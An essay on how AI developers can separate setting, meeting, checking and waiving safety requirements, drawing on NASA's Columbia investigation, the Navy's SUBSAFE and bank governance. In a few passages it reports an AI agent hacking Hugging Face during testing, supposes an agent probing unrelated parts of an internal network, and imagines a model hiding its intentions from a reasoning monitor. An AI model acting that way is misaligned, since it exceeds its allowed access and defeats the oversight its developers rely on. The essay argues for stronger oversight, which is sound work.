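# Separating safety requirements from engineering and operations inside AI developers

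## Setting, meeting and checking a safety requirement

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) must decide how safe a model has to be, build it to that standard, run it, and check that it still meets the standard. A model is a program that learns its behaviour from data. The most capable models write text and software, and when developers connect them to tools, they work as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Developers divide the safety work on these models between people and teams in different ways. Organisations in spaceflight, submarines and aviation had to decide how to divide their safety work earlier, and much of the evidence comes from them.

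A team that earns bonuses and promotions by shipping a model has a conflict of interest when the company asks it whether the model is safe enough to ship. Its members may be honest, and they probably know the model better than anyone else, but every extra week of testing delays the release they are rewarded for. Whole companies face a similar pressure. In 2026, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said that the pause hurt its competitive position and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Giving the decision to somebody outside the team removes the conflict of interest, but that person may understand the model less well.

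### From a hazard to evidence

Safety engineers begin with the hazard, which NASA (2018) defines as a state or set of conditions with the potential to cause harm. The textbook chapter *Safety* gives the example of a delivery robot that drives too fast along a pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. These conditions are a hazard even though the robot hits nobody on most days.

A safety requirement is a stated condition that a system or its operation must meet to keep a named harm acceptably unlikely. Verification means showing that the system meets the requirement, while validation means showing that it serves its intended purpose. In NASA's shorthand, verification ensures that "you built it right" and validation that "you built the right thing". A system can pass verification but fail validation if the requirement leaves out the real danger. A waiver is formal permission to proceed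 without meeting a requirement.

*Functional safety and IEC 61508* (IEC, 2004), the International Electrotechnical Commission's guide to a widely used standard for safety-related electronics, gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. An operator lifts the cover to clean the blade. Hazard analysis, the systematic search for hazards and their causes, might show that the brake must engage if the cover rises more than 5 mm, and further analysis might show that the blade must stop within one second. These requirements specify the safety function, which is what has to happen.

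A risk assessment then determines how dependable the function must be, based on whether a failure would bruise the operator's hand or amputate it, and whether operators lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. IEC grades dependability in four "safety integrity levels", with level 4 the strictest. The finished requirement in the example specifies both the function and its integrity level: when the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the motor loses power and the brake stops the blade within one second, at integrity level 2. Engineers then design the switch, the circuit and the brake to meet this requirement.

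After designing a system, engineers gather evidence that it is safe. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual sequence in eight steps, from hazard analysis through requirements and design to verification and validation, then maintenance, monitoring and documenting every change. Engineers often assemble the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

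The blade requirement contains two measurements and a grade, so an outsider with a ruler and a stopwatch could check much of it without asking the designer what it means. Separate teams can set and check requirements only if the checkers can interpret them, at least to some degree, without help from the people who wrote them.

### The four jobs

A safety requirement involves four jobs: setting it, meeting it, checking that it holds, and deciding whether work may go ahead when it does not. One person can do all four on a small project, but they are still different jobs because each requires different knowledge and a mistake in each does different damage.

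A developer can set a standard before its products meet it, as OpenAI did in October 2026 when it updated its Model Spec, the public document on how it wants its models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to the company, its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text and it was exploring training methods to close the gap. Such a gap is reasonable if the document is a roadmap, but if it is a safety requirement, admitting the gap would oblige somebody to stop the work or grant a waiver. A developer therefore needs to be clear about which kind of document it has written.

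The National Academies recommend a verification and validation team separate from the people who write the requirements and the people who implement them. For systems that learn from data, this team should also specify and collect its own test data. Otherwise the test data could have the same gap as the builders' data, and the system would pass anyway. The same chapter also suggests having several teams develop the requirements independently and treating agreement between them as a sign that the requirements are valid. This costs more, and few organisations will like it.

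The builders still cannot leave safety to others. In traditional practice, developers do much of the safety analysis themselves because it depends on seeing the design. Independent reviewers then scrutinise the analysis. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) add in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that the degree of independence generally rises with the potential for harm. A sensible division therefore leaves much of the safety work with the engineering team and mainly gives the final decision to others.

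The power to grant exceptions gets less attention than the other jobs, but it can undo all of them, because a strict requirement that is easy to waive is lenient in practice. NASA's *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021) treats requests for relief as normal, and even as part of setting proper requirements, but each request must name the requirement, give the reasons for departing from it, and describe the change in risk to the public, the workforce, the crew and the mission. It must also state when, if ever, the project will comply and what it will do about the risk in the meantime. It must include the findings of the project's technical authority, an office that owns requirements and waivers and is not responsible for schedule or cost. Where human safety is at stake, the people who will bear the risk, or their official spokespersons, must formally agree to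 assume it. The appropriate authorities must also accept any increase in risk, separately from the approval of the request, before the process is complete.

### One requirement, followed through a model's life

AI developers write many of their safety requirements into frontier safety frameworks, published rules that link dangerous capabilities in their models to required safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which such a framework calls for further safeguards. The following requirement, simplified from this kind of rule, serves as the example from here on:

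> No model above the cyber capability threshold reaches users, or internal agents with network access, before its safeguards are verified.

The hazard is that a model able to break into computers could be available to strangers or connected to a network without proven safeguards. The requirement states reasonably clearly what has to happen, but it has no counterpart to the blade's integrity level. "Verified" could mean that one engineer tried to get past the filters for an afternoon, or that an outside team attacked them for a month. Whoever sets the requirement must also specify which tests place a model above the threshold, how much effort the safeguards must withstand, and how often they may fail.

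"Safeguards" also covers two kinds of measure. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and can put controls around the model, such as filters, monitors and limits on what it can access. *Safety* uses an example from the engineer Nancy Leveson to show why both matter. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve keeps the pressure from building up. Training a model to refuse more reliably is like thickening the walls. A control that still works after the model has misbehaved is like the valve, and a different team often builds such controls.

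The term "network access" also has to cover everything an agent can reach, not only what its operators intended to give it. During testing in July 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this incident that developers should not rely on sandboxes (sealed computing environments) alone to contain highly capable models.

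The table shows one way to allocate the work. It adapts the functional-safety steps to the example and does not describe any particular company.

| Stage | Setting | Meeting | Checking | Where the work changes hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Requirement owners define the threshold and the tests for it | Training and security teams keep the model off the network | Evaluators test intermediate versions of the model | Trainers pass the model and its training record to evaluators |
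| Evaluation | Owners state what evidence counts as "verified" | Safeguard engineers build filters, monitors and access limits | Evaluators measure cyber ability, then attack the safeguards | Evaluators pass results to whoever decides on release |
| Release, internal and then public | Owners state which users, tools and networks the approval covers | Product and infrastructure teams switch on the approved safeguards | Evaluators confirm that the running system matches the one they tested | The release team passes limits and alarms to operators |
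| Maintenance | Owners list the changes that cancel an approval | Operators keep the safeguards working | Evaluators repeat the tests after such changes | Operators report incidents and surprises back to the owners |

At each stage, somebody also needs the decision right, meaning recognised authority to make a particular decision, such as to release, pause or resume. The handovers between jobs deserve as much care as the jobs themselves. An evaluator who reports that "the safeguards held" tells the release team very little without also naming the model version, the tools it could use and the attacks that nobody had time to try.

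An exception can come up at any stage. Suppose the monitor does not yet cover one internal tool, and a research group wants to use the new model with that tool, on the network, this week. Most of NASA's list applies here. The group can give its reasons, estimate the added risk, name the date by which the monitor will cover the tool, and have a person watch the sessions until then. But it cannot get the consent of those who bear the risk, which is also on the list. An astronaut can sign a form, but the people whose computers a runaway agent might attack are outside the company, and nobody knows beforehand who they are. Someone inside the company has to stand in for them, and it is hard to see how that could be the research group.

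### Where AI strains the sequence

Under IEC's guide, the safety requirements "must be fully determined before designing" the protective system. The maker of the cleaning machine can comply because it knows from the start that the machine will have a blade, but AI developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. The example requirement is therefore conditional. It sets a threshold in advance, and the duty to verify safeguards begins when a model crosses it. This works only if the threshold and the safeguards are ready when the test results arrive. By then the model is finished, it has cost a lot of money, and people want to use it.

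In August 2026, OpenAI began rewriting its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, after a model named Astra neared the critical cyber threshold, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company was therefore revising a requirement when a model was already close to triggering it, rather than settling the requirement beforehand. It may have learned something about the danger or found the old rule inconvenient, and the timing alone is not enough to tell which. Safeguards also cost money, and Constantin puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A team that pays for this from its own budget has a reason to find the monitoring excessive, even if it is right about the engineering.

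One remedy is to tie the duty to something developers can measure earlier. OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set level of ability. They favour basing these levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, combined with other evaluations. According to InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This second gap is serious for the cyber example, because a model could become a better hacker by reasoning for longer without any change in its perplexity.

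Verification is also weaker. An engineer can write a specification for a brake, but a learned component's specification is, in effect, its training data, which the National Academies point out can never cover every input. Checkers have to rely on testing, and some of the assumptions behind their tests can't be checked before deployment, such as the assumption that the unfamiliar cases they tried resemble the ones to come. The chapter draws mostly on machine vision and vehicles. The difficulty is probably greater for a general-purpose model, because users can ask it for anything.

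Developers respond to this uncertainty by using several protections at once, so that one can catch what another misses. OpenAI combines sandboxing, monitoring and alignment training, which teaches a model to follow human intentions. This approach works only to the extent that the layers fail independently. Safety engineers use the term common cause failure when one fault disables several defences together, and McDermid and colleagues suggest using such concepts to assess AI guardrails. A possible example is a model that stops writing its intentions into its visible reasoning, because its alignment may have failed and the monitor has much less evidence to work with at the same time. Somebody therefore has to check the layers in combination, which is awkward if each belongs to a different team.

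Traditional safety engineering also judges a product in its place of use. A humanoid robot needs gentle force limits in a care home, but in a factory it may mostly need a reliable way to be disabled before maintenance. The developer of a general model does not know where it will be used, so frontier frameworks concentrate on what the model can do. McDermid and colleagues doubt that analysis without a context is easy even for simple parts. One of them advised on an electric motor for cars, and the different ways of mounting it made it harder to analyse than an actual vehicle would have been. For the cyber requirement, approval of a model as a chat service is therefore little evidence that the same model meets the requirement when it runs as an agent inside a company network.

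In older industries, the critical decision is whether to deploy, and the independent check comes just before it. AI developers use new models internally first. OpenAI recognises three stages: research in sandboxes, internal deployment to employees and external deployment. It requires a safety review before a model advances, and company and board committees may examine that review. A check timed for public release would miss the first two stages. Outside assessors have also begun to work at earlier stages. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose initial work concerns alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,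 pledged in September.

A model can also change after it is approved. McDermid and colleagues contrast traditional systems, whose updates have tended to get lighter scrutiny than the original deployment, with frontier AI, which has much faster development cycles and which users can adapt once they have it. A lighter check is defensible when an update replaces a worn brake with an identical one, but further training, a new tool or a revised filter can change the properties that the evaluators tested. If a developer revises its cyber filter every week and verifies it every quarter, it spends most of the quarter running a version that nobody has verified.

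## An authority that owns the requirements: NASA and the US Navy

The strictest way to divide safety work is to give authority over the requirements, and every waiver of them, to an office that is not responsible for schedule or cost. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board urged NASA to create such an office after the space shuttle Columbia broke up during reentry in February 2003, killing the seven people aboard. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributes the loss as much to NASA's structure and culture as to the foam.

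### A programme with all the powers

The Space Shuttle programme controlled schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and waivers. If a requirement would delay a launch, the people responsible for the launch date could waive the requirement, and this could go wrong even if they weren't reckless.

NASA had safety staff outside the programme, but the programme largely paid for them. Programmes "bought" safety services from NASA's field centres, so a programme's budget affected how much oversight it received, and safety staff depended on the people they oversaw for their livelihoods. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters, and ran a pre-launch review in which he had to assess his own activities. According to the board, safety staff could either rubber-stamp the programme's analysis or try to win a committee argument against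 people who almost always had more information.

NASA had known about this weakness for years. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and safety staff at the centres still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, criticised this funding in 1990, but NASA still did not centralise it. By 2003 a safety office at headquarters signed the certificate of flight readiness before each launch, but it could not run the detailed analyses that might have given it a reason to refuse.

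The programme had also accumulated many waivers. Its list of critical items tracked 5,396 hazards, 4,222 of them in the most serious class, where a failure could destroy the orbiter and kill its crew. About 77 per cent of the hazards in that class (3,233) had waivers, and more than 36 per cent of these waivers had gone ten years without a review.

The number of waivers is weaker evidence against NASA than it seems, because NASA granted one whenever it could not redesign or replace a critical component, and every spacecraft will have some components like that. Bryan O'Connor, then NASA's chief of safety, points out in *Some Safety Lessons Learned* that a vehicle meeting every standard for carrying people would probably be too heavy to fly. The unreviewed waivers are harder to defend, because an engineer's reason for accepting a part in 1990 may no longer hold once the vehicle has aged, and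 the programme had no routine for checking.

### How foam strikes became acceptable

The Shuttle's specifications did not allow for foam debris, but foam came off the tank, possibly on every mission. On about a tenth of the flights with visible evidence, some of it came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of insulation near a strut that joined the tank to the orbiter.

After the first foam strikes, engineers concluded that the orbiter could tolerate the damage, and NASA flew again. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, that decision became a precedent. Engineers took later strikes as evidence that the design was behaving as predicted, and with each safe landing they came to regard a wider range of damage as familiar. They called such strikes "in-family", meaning within past experience. NASA had also budgeted from the start for replacing damaged heat tiles, so foam damage looked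 like a maintenance cost.

In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a large piece of bipod foam damaged a ring on one of the booster rockets. Managers had formally classified earlier losses of bipod foam as "in-flight anomalies", but they gave this one the lower status of an "action". They set the deadline for a fix after the next flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's last flight. Because NASA's problem database included only foam strikes classified as anomalies, anyone who searched it for a trend would have missed this strike, the biggest to date.

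While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to show that the damage was dangerous without pictures that might have proved it. They relied partly on a computer model called Crater, although the foam was 400 times larger than the objects Crater could properly handle. The head of the mission management team looked up the rationale for flying after the October strike and called it "lousy" in an email.

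The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance, in which a group repeatedly accepts departures from its own standard until they seem normal. She developed the idea in a study of Challenger, where hot gas had eroded the rubber seals of the booster rockets on flight after flight, and later worked on the Columbia board's staff. In a chapter of a 2006 NASA history of spaceflight, she argues that the managers did not think they were gambling. Flights with damage were followed by flights with little or none, so engineers seemed to have solved the problem. Managers also saw shocking events as too unusual to recur and frequent ones as the machine's ordinary behaviour.

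Vaughan also explains why nobody outside the project corrected the error. Political and budget decisions had pushed NASA towards what she calls a culture of production, in which deadlines and efficiency competed with engineering judgement. People higher up depended on the project's engineers for information, and received their conclusion that the risk was acceptable. Vaughan calls an organisation's tendency to hide a problem's seriousness from those who could intervene, even when nobody is deliberately concealing it, structural secrecy.

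The repetition is good evidence for Vaughan's account, because two accidents 17 years apart followed the same course under different administrators, so a few careless individuals are an unlikely explanation. But she and the board knew the outcomes when they looked back, and engineers also accept many anomalies that never destroy anything. O'Connor adds that the board published seven volumes of factual information, none of it about the organisational causes, and that its case for those causes rested on a fairly short discussion in the first volume. Readers can therefore check the physics of the foam strike much more closely than the diagnosis of NASA's culture.

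Before the Challenger accident, worried engineers had written a series of memos about the seals. Vaughan found no similar series about foam before Columbia's last flight, so a safety office that waited for complaints would have had nothing to act on.

### The board's remedy, power by power

The board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority for the Shuttle. It proposed many powers for the authority because each would block a different way for the programme to go back to judging itself.

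The authority would develop and maintain the technical standards for every Shuttle project. The programme would still design the vehicle and decide what missions to fly, but it could not lower the standards. Only the authority could grant waivers, so the programme could not exempt itself from a standard either.

The authority would also own the hazard reports and the "failure mode and effects analysis", a systematic record of how each part can fail and what would follow. It would look for trends and analyse the Shuttle as a whole. In 2001 the programme had stopped requiring Boeing, the contractor for this work, to analyse hazards across the whole vehicle, and Boeing then studied them only within each subsystem. That approach was poorly suited to foam, which came off the tank, managed by one office, and damaged the orbiter, managed by another.

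The most important power in the foam case was probably the power to decide what counts as an anomaly. Nobody requests a waiver until somebody admits that a requirement is unmet. Once managers had classed foam strikes as familiar, they could fly without asking permission, so even an incorruptible waiver office would have received no request. Under the recommendation, the managers who wanted to launch in late 2002 could not have downgraded the October strike themselves.

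The authority would then verify launch readiness independently. A 2002 task force had proposed a "three keys" system in which NASA, the operating contractor and an independent safety body would each hold a key, so that the safety body could block any launch. The board did not think this was perfect, but it agreed that an independent body should be able to halt flight preparations or intervene after launch. The authority would also approve the terms for recertifying the ageing Shuttle.

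Finally, NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. Separate funding would protect its staff's jobs and also let them pay for tests to check whether their objections to a decision are right. During its investigation, the board tested how well the panels on the wing's leading edge withstood a strike. NASA had never tested them against bipod foam, and its safety staff had lacked the authority to order such tests.

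The proposed authority would make technical decisions itself and answer for them, whereas an ordinary overseer comments on decisions that somebody else makes. The board also wanted conventional safety oversight, and recommended that the headquarters safety office have its own resources and direct authority over the Shuttle's safety staff.

### SUBSAFE

The board took much of this design from the US Navy. In April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a test dive with 129 people aboard. Two months later the Navy began SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent flooding in submarines and help them recover if flooding starts. The Navy limited each submarine's depth and manoeuvres until it had passed an independent recertification. A captain or shipyard did not have to show that a boat was dangerous to keep it in shallower water, whereas the engineers who asked for pictures of Columbia's wing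 had to show that the shuttle was in danger.

Under SUBSAFE, programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule, a technical authority owns the requirements, and a separate organisation verifies compliance. A programme manager who wants to tailor a requirement to a particular project needs approval from both the technical authority and the compliance organisation. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Navy granted few waivers under this system and that budget pressure had relatively little effect on it.

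Certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning facts about a part or a job that come from observations, measurements or tests and that somebody else can verify. A pipe joint therefore needs an inspection record, even if an experienced welder says it is sound. Many of the Shuttle's hazard reports would not have met this standard. Board investigators found hazards that the programme had accepted because engineers "believed" something or because earlier flights had gone well.

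Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, also separates technical authority from programme management. Its director serves at least eight years, long enough to outlast many project deadlines, and it keeps a history of why each technical requirement exists. O'Connor's account of a rocket that lightning destroyed in 1987 shows why such a history is useful. NASA had updated its weather rules after lightning struck Apollo 12, but the officials who decided to launch in 1987 had no record of why the rules existed.

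Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in October 2003 that the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. In the forty years after SUBSAFE began, the Navy lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE certified.

Chance cannot plausibly explain so large a fall, but SUBSAFE may not explain all of it. The earlier period includes boats from the First World War, and the Navy changed its hulls, propulsion, navigation and training over the following decades. Leaving out Scorpion is fair when measuring how certified boats fare. But nobody knows for certain why it sank, so its loss is weak evidence that certification would have saved it.

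Even if SUBSAFE deserves most of the credit, its record cannot show which part of the programme was responsible, because it combines separate authority with strict evidence requirements, stable funding and extensive training based on past accidents. The board also chose its comparisons from organisations already known for safety. Its third example, the Aerospace Corporation, independently verifies Air Force launches. The board cites a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for these launches against 14.6 per cent for commercial ones, but the rockets and payloads may also have differed. A better test would include organisations that failed despite having a strong technical authority, but the board gives no such examples.

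The Navy built and operated difficult machines for decades while keeping requirements separate from programme management. This answers the practical objection that such a separation would stop the work from getting done.

### What NASA built

NASA's attempt to copy the arrangement began badly. It learned that the board would recommend some kind of safety centre and started designing one before the report came out. The resulting NASA Engineering and Safety Center could re-examine old anomalies, but it did not own requirements or waivers, so NASA had to begin again on a separate authority. Vaughan, who attended meetings at the agency, writes in her chapter for NASA that staff resisted the board's structure partly because it conflicted with their ideas about who should be accountable. They had a point, because if a programme manager must answer for a mission but someone else can refuse a waiver,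 it is harder to say who was responsible when something goes wrong.

NASA asked an outside group to judge its reforms against the board's intent, but O'Connor says that the group's management team, the board members it consulted and NASA's leaders interpreted that intent differently. He describes false starts, uneven application and misunderstandings that persisted years later.

By 2005 NASA had an Independent Technical Authority. Senior experts called technical warrant holders exercised its powers, and their budgets and management chain were separate from those of the projects. The warrant holders relied on "trusted agents", engineers who did assignments for them while also working on the projects.

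NASA later replaced this with a more distributed system. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* gives individuals at several levels delegated authority in three fields: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. Programme leaders decide cost, schedule and performance, while these individuals decide which technical requirements apply and must approve any relief from them. A programme therefore still cannot waive its own technical requirements, which was the most important part of the board's proposal. O'Connor considered NASA's governance and safety culture as good as they had been for a long time, though as head of safety he was not a neutral judge.

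Money remained a concern 15 years after the board had insisted on separate funding and 28 years after the auditors had. NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018), a decision memo that followed a review of the system, called for a plan to deal with a risk of under-funding in the health and medical authority.

The power to classify events came up again with Boeing's Starliner capsule, which carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in 2024 but had such serious trouble on the way that they came home in another company's spacecraft. In February 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, declared the flight a "Type A mishap", the gravest category. According to ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026), Isaacman said that NASA should have done so from the start, and cited internal pressure to keep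 Boeing in the programme and flights on track. His explanation closely resembles the board's account of foam. It leaves unclear whether the technical authorities objected and lost, agreed with the managers, or had no say in the classification, and each of these problems would need a different fix.

### A simulated authority

NASA also asked a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included Nancy Leveson to help assess the new authority. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) reports the result. The group began with Leveson's hazard analysis method, which treats accidents as failures of control, and listed about 250 risks. The authority might approve something unsafe, block something safe, take too long, or make good decisions that had no effect on the vehicle. People usually fear only the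 first of these in a safety office, but blocking and delay can be just as fatal to the office because it loses support.

The group then built a simulation from nine connected models, covering factors such as the launch rate, the Shuttle's age, safety staffing and the authority's own standing. These factors affect one another over time. A successful launch, for example, raises expectations and schedule pressure, which can reduce safety work long before an accident happens. An earlier, cruder version represented an independent authority by assuming better reporting, better reviews and more power for safety staff, and risk fell in that version. That result is nearly circular, because those assumptions amount to assuming that the reform works.

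In the later analysis, Dulac and colleagues tested whether the authority would survive. They ran the simulation 200 times, randomly varying the settings that described the authority by up to 30 per cent in either direction. In more than 75 per cent of the runs, the authority succeeded and kept risk low for a long time. In less than a quarter, the authority rose quickly and then collapsed, though they give no exact figure.

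The authority's collapse began with some combination of too few resources, too few staff and too little support. As incidents accumulated, the experts had less time for each, so they investigated badly and fixed less, which led to more incidents. The authority lost credibility, and past a certain point its decline became self-reinforcing. Accidents then persuaded managers to spend more on safety, but by that time the experts had too little standing to make much difference. Overwhelmed with problems, they started issuing large numbers of waivers to keep the Shuttle flying, although the board had wanted the authority to prevent easy waivers.

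Waivers gave a poor warning in the simulation, because their number grew sharply only when risk was already rising fast. The number of incidents under investigation responded sooner, but it can mislead if people stop reporting problems to the authority. The researchers thought one of the most promising early signs was whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers, since employees know which jobs carry prestige.

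Even in the good runs, the authority slowly weakened as success led people to regard safety as a solved problem and move resources elsewhere. The group also found a flaw in the actual design. Warrant holders were protected from project pressure, but trusted agents were not, and employees outside the authority did much of the safety analysis. A warrant holder with complete formal independence could therefore base decisions on the work of people who lacked that protection.

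The 75 per cent is the share of runs that went well, not an estimate of NASA's chance of success. The researchers chose the range that the runs covered, around a baseline drawn from NASA's plan and their own experience of the agency. If NASA had given the authority half the planned staff, the real case would have fallen outside that range. The causes of collapse are more useful than the percentage because readers can examine the relationships that produce them, and organisations can check those relationships against their own experience.

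### From submarines to frontier models

Submarine designers work with sea water, steel and pipes, whose behaviour engineers have measured for generations. The Navy can write a standard, record the reason for it and apply it to boats that take years to build. AI developers still disagree about what to measure, and they release new models within months. While OpenAI was rewriting its framework with Astra close to the critical cyber threshold, an authority that owned the company's requirements would have had no mature standard to defend. It could still have decided which version of the framework applied to Astra and recorded why.

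Scholars also disagree about how well such examples apply to other organisations. The board drew partly on research into "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous technology with few accidents. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the conclusions of this research have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. If this is right, an AI developer has even more reason to doubt that copying the Navy's structure would produce the Navy's results.

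Keeping the authority's staff expert is the harder practical problem. Naval Reactors keeps its headquarters staff up to date by rotating them through field posts. Knowledge of frontier models goes out of date faster, and most of the people who have it are building the next models. A developer could let them advise the authority part-time, but like NASA's trusted agents, they would then work for the projects they helped to judge. Full-time staff would be safer from pressure but might understand the models less well. A reasonable compromise is to rotate people through the authority for a fixed period, during which the product team has no influence over their pay or promotion.

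The Navy's approach to evidence applies only partly to AI, because a tested model may not stay much the same for years as an inspected weld does. The Navy's rule against relying on someone's assurance still makes sense for AI developers. For the cyber requirement, a safeguard team would have to hand over records that let another team repeat its tests.

AI agents are more like the Shuttle than the submarine in that companies release them as finished products while still discovering what they do. NASA likewise treated the Shuttle as an operational vehicle although it was still experimental, and every mission produced anomalies. Suppose a monitor repeatedly detects an agent probing parts of the internal network that have nothing to do with its task. Nothing bad happens, and after the tenth report the team that runs the agent starts to treat the probing as a quirk, or "in-family" in NASA's term.

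For this reason, the power to decide what counts as an anomaly may be the easiest part of the board's design to bring into an AI company, and among the most valuable. The developer doesn't need a settled theory of model safety. It has to write down what the agent should do, log every departure whether or not anyone considers it serious, and let somebody outside the team decide when the probing is a breach. The outsider will sometimes object to a harmless quirk, which will take up time and annoy people, but the team's own judgement gets worse each time a departure is repeated and nothing bad happens.

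An AI developer could also give its safety authority sole control of waivers, but the number of requests could overwhelm the authority. Changing models and tools every week will produce a steady stream of requests, and the simulated authority collapsed when it had more problems than its staff could investigate. If the authority declined to review most requests, those decisions would return to the product teams.

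The Navy kept SUBSAFE manageable by limiting it to flooding and recovery and leaving other submarine dangers to other programmes. An AI developer could similarly start with a few requirements whose violation would be hardest to reverse, such as the cyber requirement. The authority would need its own staff and computing power to test compliance, funded from a budget that the product teams do not control.

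## How AI developers divide the work

Banks had a problem similar to NASA's, because their traders earned money by taking risks that somebody else was supposed to limit. Many banks now use the three lines model, which divides risk work between the people who run an activity, the people who oversee and challenge them, and internal auditors who check both groups. It gives overseers less power than the Columbia board wanted for NASA's technical authority, because the people who run the activity still make the decisions, while the overseers mostly advise, monitor and object. AI developers have adopted parts of the model under other names, and the European Union's code for the most capable AI models closely resembles it.

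### The three lines model in an AI company

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), the governance researcher Jonas Schuett sets out who would do each job at a developer. Research leads and product managers are responsible for the risks their work creates because they run that work. Each would be a risk owner, the named person who must keep a given risk within its limit. Responsibility extends up through their managers to an executive such as the chief technology officer or the chief scientist. Schuett advises against sharing responsibility between several executives, because that can dilute it.

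Risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff act as overseers. They supply expertise that researchers lack, draft policies, and challenge the way the research and product teams handle risk. Whether someone counts as an overseer depends on their duties rather than their job title. A lawyer who only writes opinions is an overseer, but one who must personally ensure that the company obeys a law is running part of the activity being overseen. Schuett thinks companies should generally avoid making technical safety and ethics teams overseers, even though they seem suited to the role, because in practice these teams rarely see risk management as their responsibility.

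An internal audit function is a permanent unit inside the company that judges how well the company manages its risks. It reports to the board of directors, and management has no authority over it. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of internal auditing, which includes a safety team testing a colleague's model.

Under the cyber requirement from the first section, the manager of the safeguard team would own the risk that the filters fail. Risk staff would ask whether an afternoon of attacks was enough to verify the filters. The auditors would examine the process rather than the filters, for instance by checking whether anyone repeated the tests after the last change and whether the board heard about the failed tests.

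This model goes wrong in ways the Columbia investigators would have recognised. Schuett cites four weaknesses that Arndorfer and Minto identified in 2015. Companies have tended to reward risk-takers more for profit than for caution. Overseers are too close to the risk-takers and absorb their attitudes. Overseers often know too little to challenge the risk-takers. The quality of internal audit depends on the auditors' skills. Other critics add that overseers may not realise they see only what the product teams choose to show them, and that extra layers of oversight cost money and create a false sense of security.

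In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent of those who knew the model reported that their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence is a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, which concerns only internal audit. Managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. This is weak support for the model, because an audit can reassure managers without making anything safer. Past scandals at companies that used the model are slight evidence against it, although those companies may have implemented it badly.

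### The case for internal audit

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues for the auditors in particular. Most outside directors work part-time and learn about the company from the executives they are supposed to oversee. A head of internal audit can tell them how far to trust the risk estimates they can get from a chief risk officer.

At an AI developer, much of this work would concern evaluations. Auditors could ask which tests the company decided not to run. They could try to predict later results from early ones, to see how much the tests reveal about a model's behaviour elsewhere. They could also sit in on the meetings where staff interpret the results, because people who built a model may play down a worrying finding without realising it. Under some frontier safety frameworks, finding safeguards inadequate could force an expensive pause. This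 gives everyone involved a reason to find them adequate, so auditors could check whether colleagues had treated the assessment as a formality.

Schuett also suggests that auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. If an engineer sees signs of dangerous behaviour and their research lead threatens to fire anyone who objects, the engineer needs to be able to tell someone who does not report to that lead. Unlike telling a journalist, telling an auditor keeps sensitive technical details inside the company.

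Schuett's example of a badly informed board is OpenAI's in November 2023, when directors dismissed Sam Altman and then had to resign. They reportedly believed he had withheld information from them. Schuett concedes that nobody can tell whether an internal audit function would have changed anything.

Internal auditors would delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its risk assessment methods. Fixing them and repeating the assessment might have added weeks or months. Executives also find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Outside auditors are harder to influence, but they know less about the company, see it only at intervals, and may not get access to confidential research. Schuett wants companies to use both and coordinate them to some extent,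 because a board that receives several unconnected reports can suffer from "assurance fatigue".

Staffing is probably the most serious difficulty, because few people know both auditing and frontier AI. There was also no established method for auditing a frontier developer when Schuett wrote. An auditor who cannot judge an evaluation can only confirm that it took place, and so would miss the box-ticking that an audit is meant to detect. Even a mediocre auditor could catch simpler failures, such as a test that nobody ran or a result that never reached the directors.

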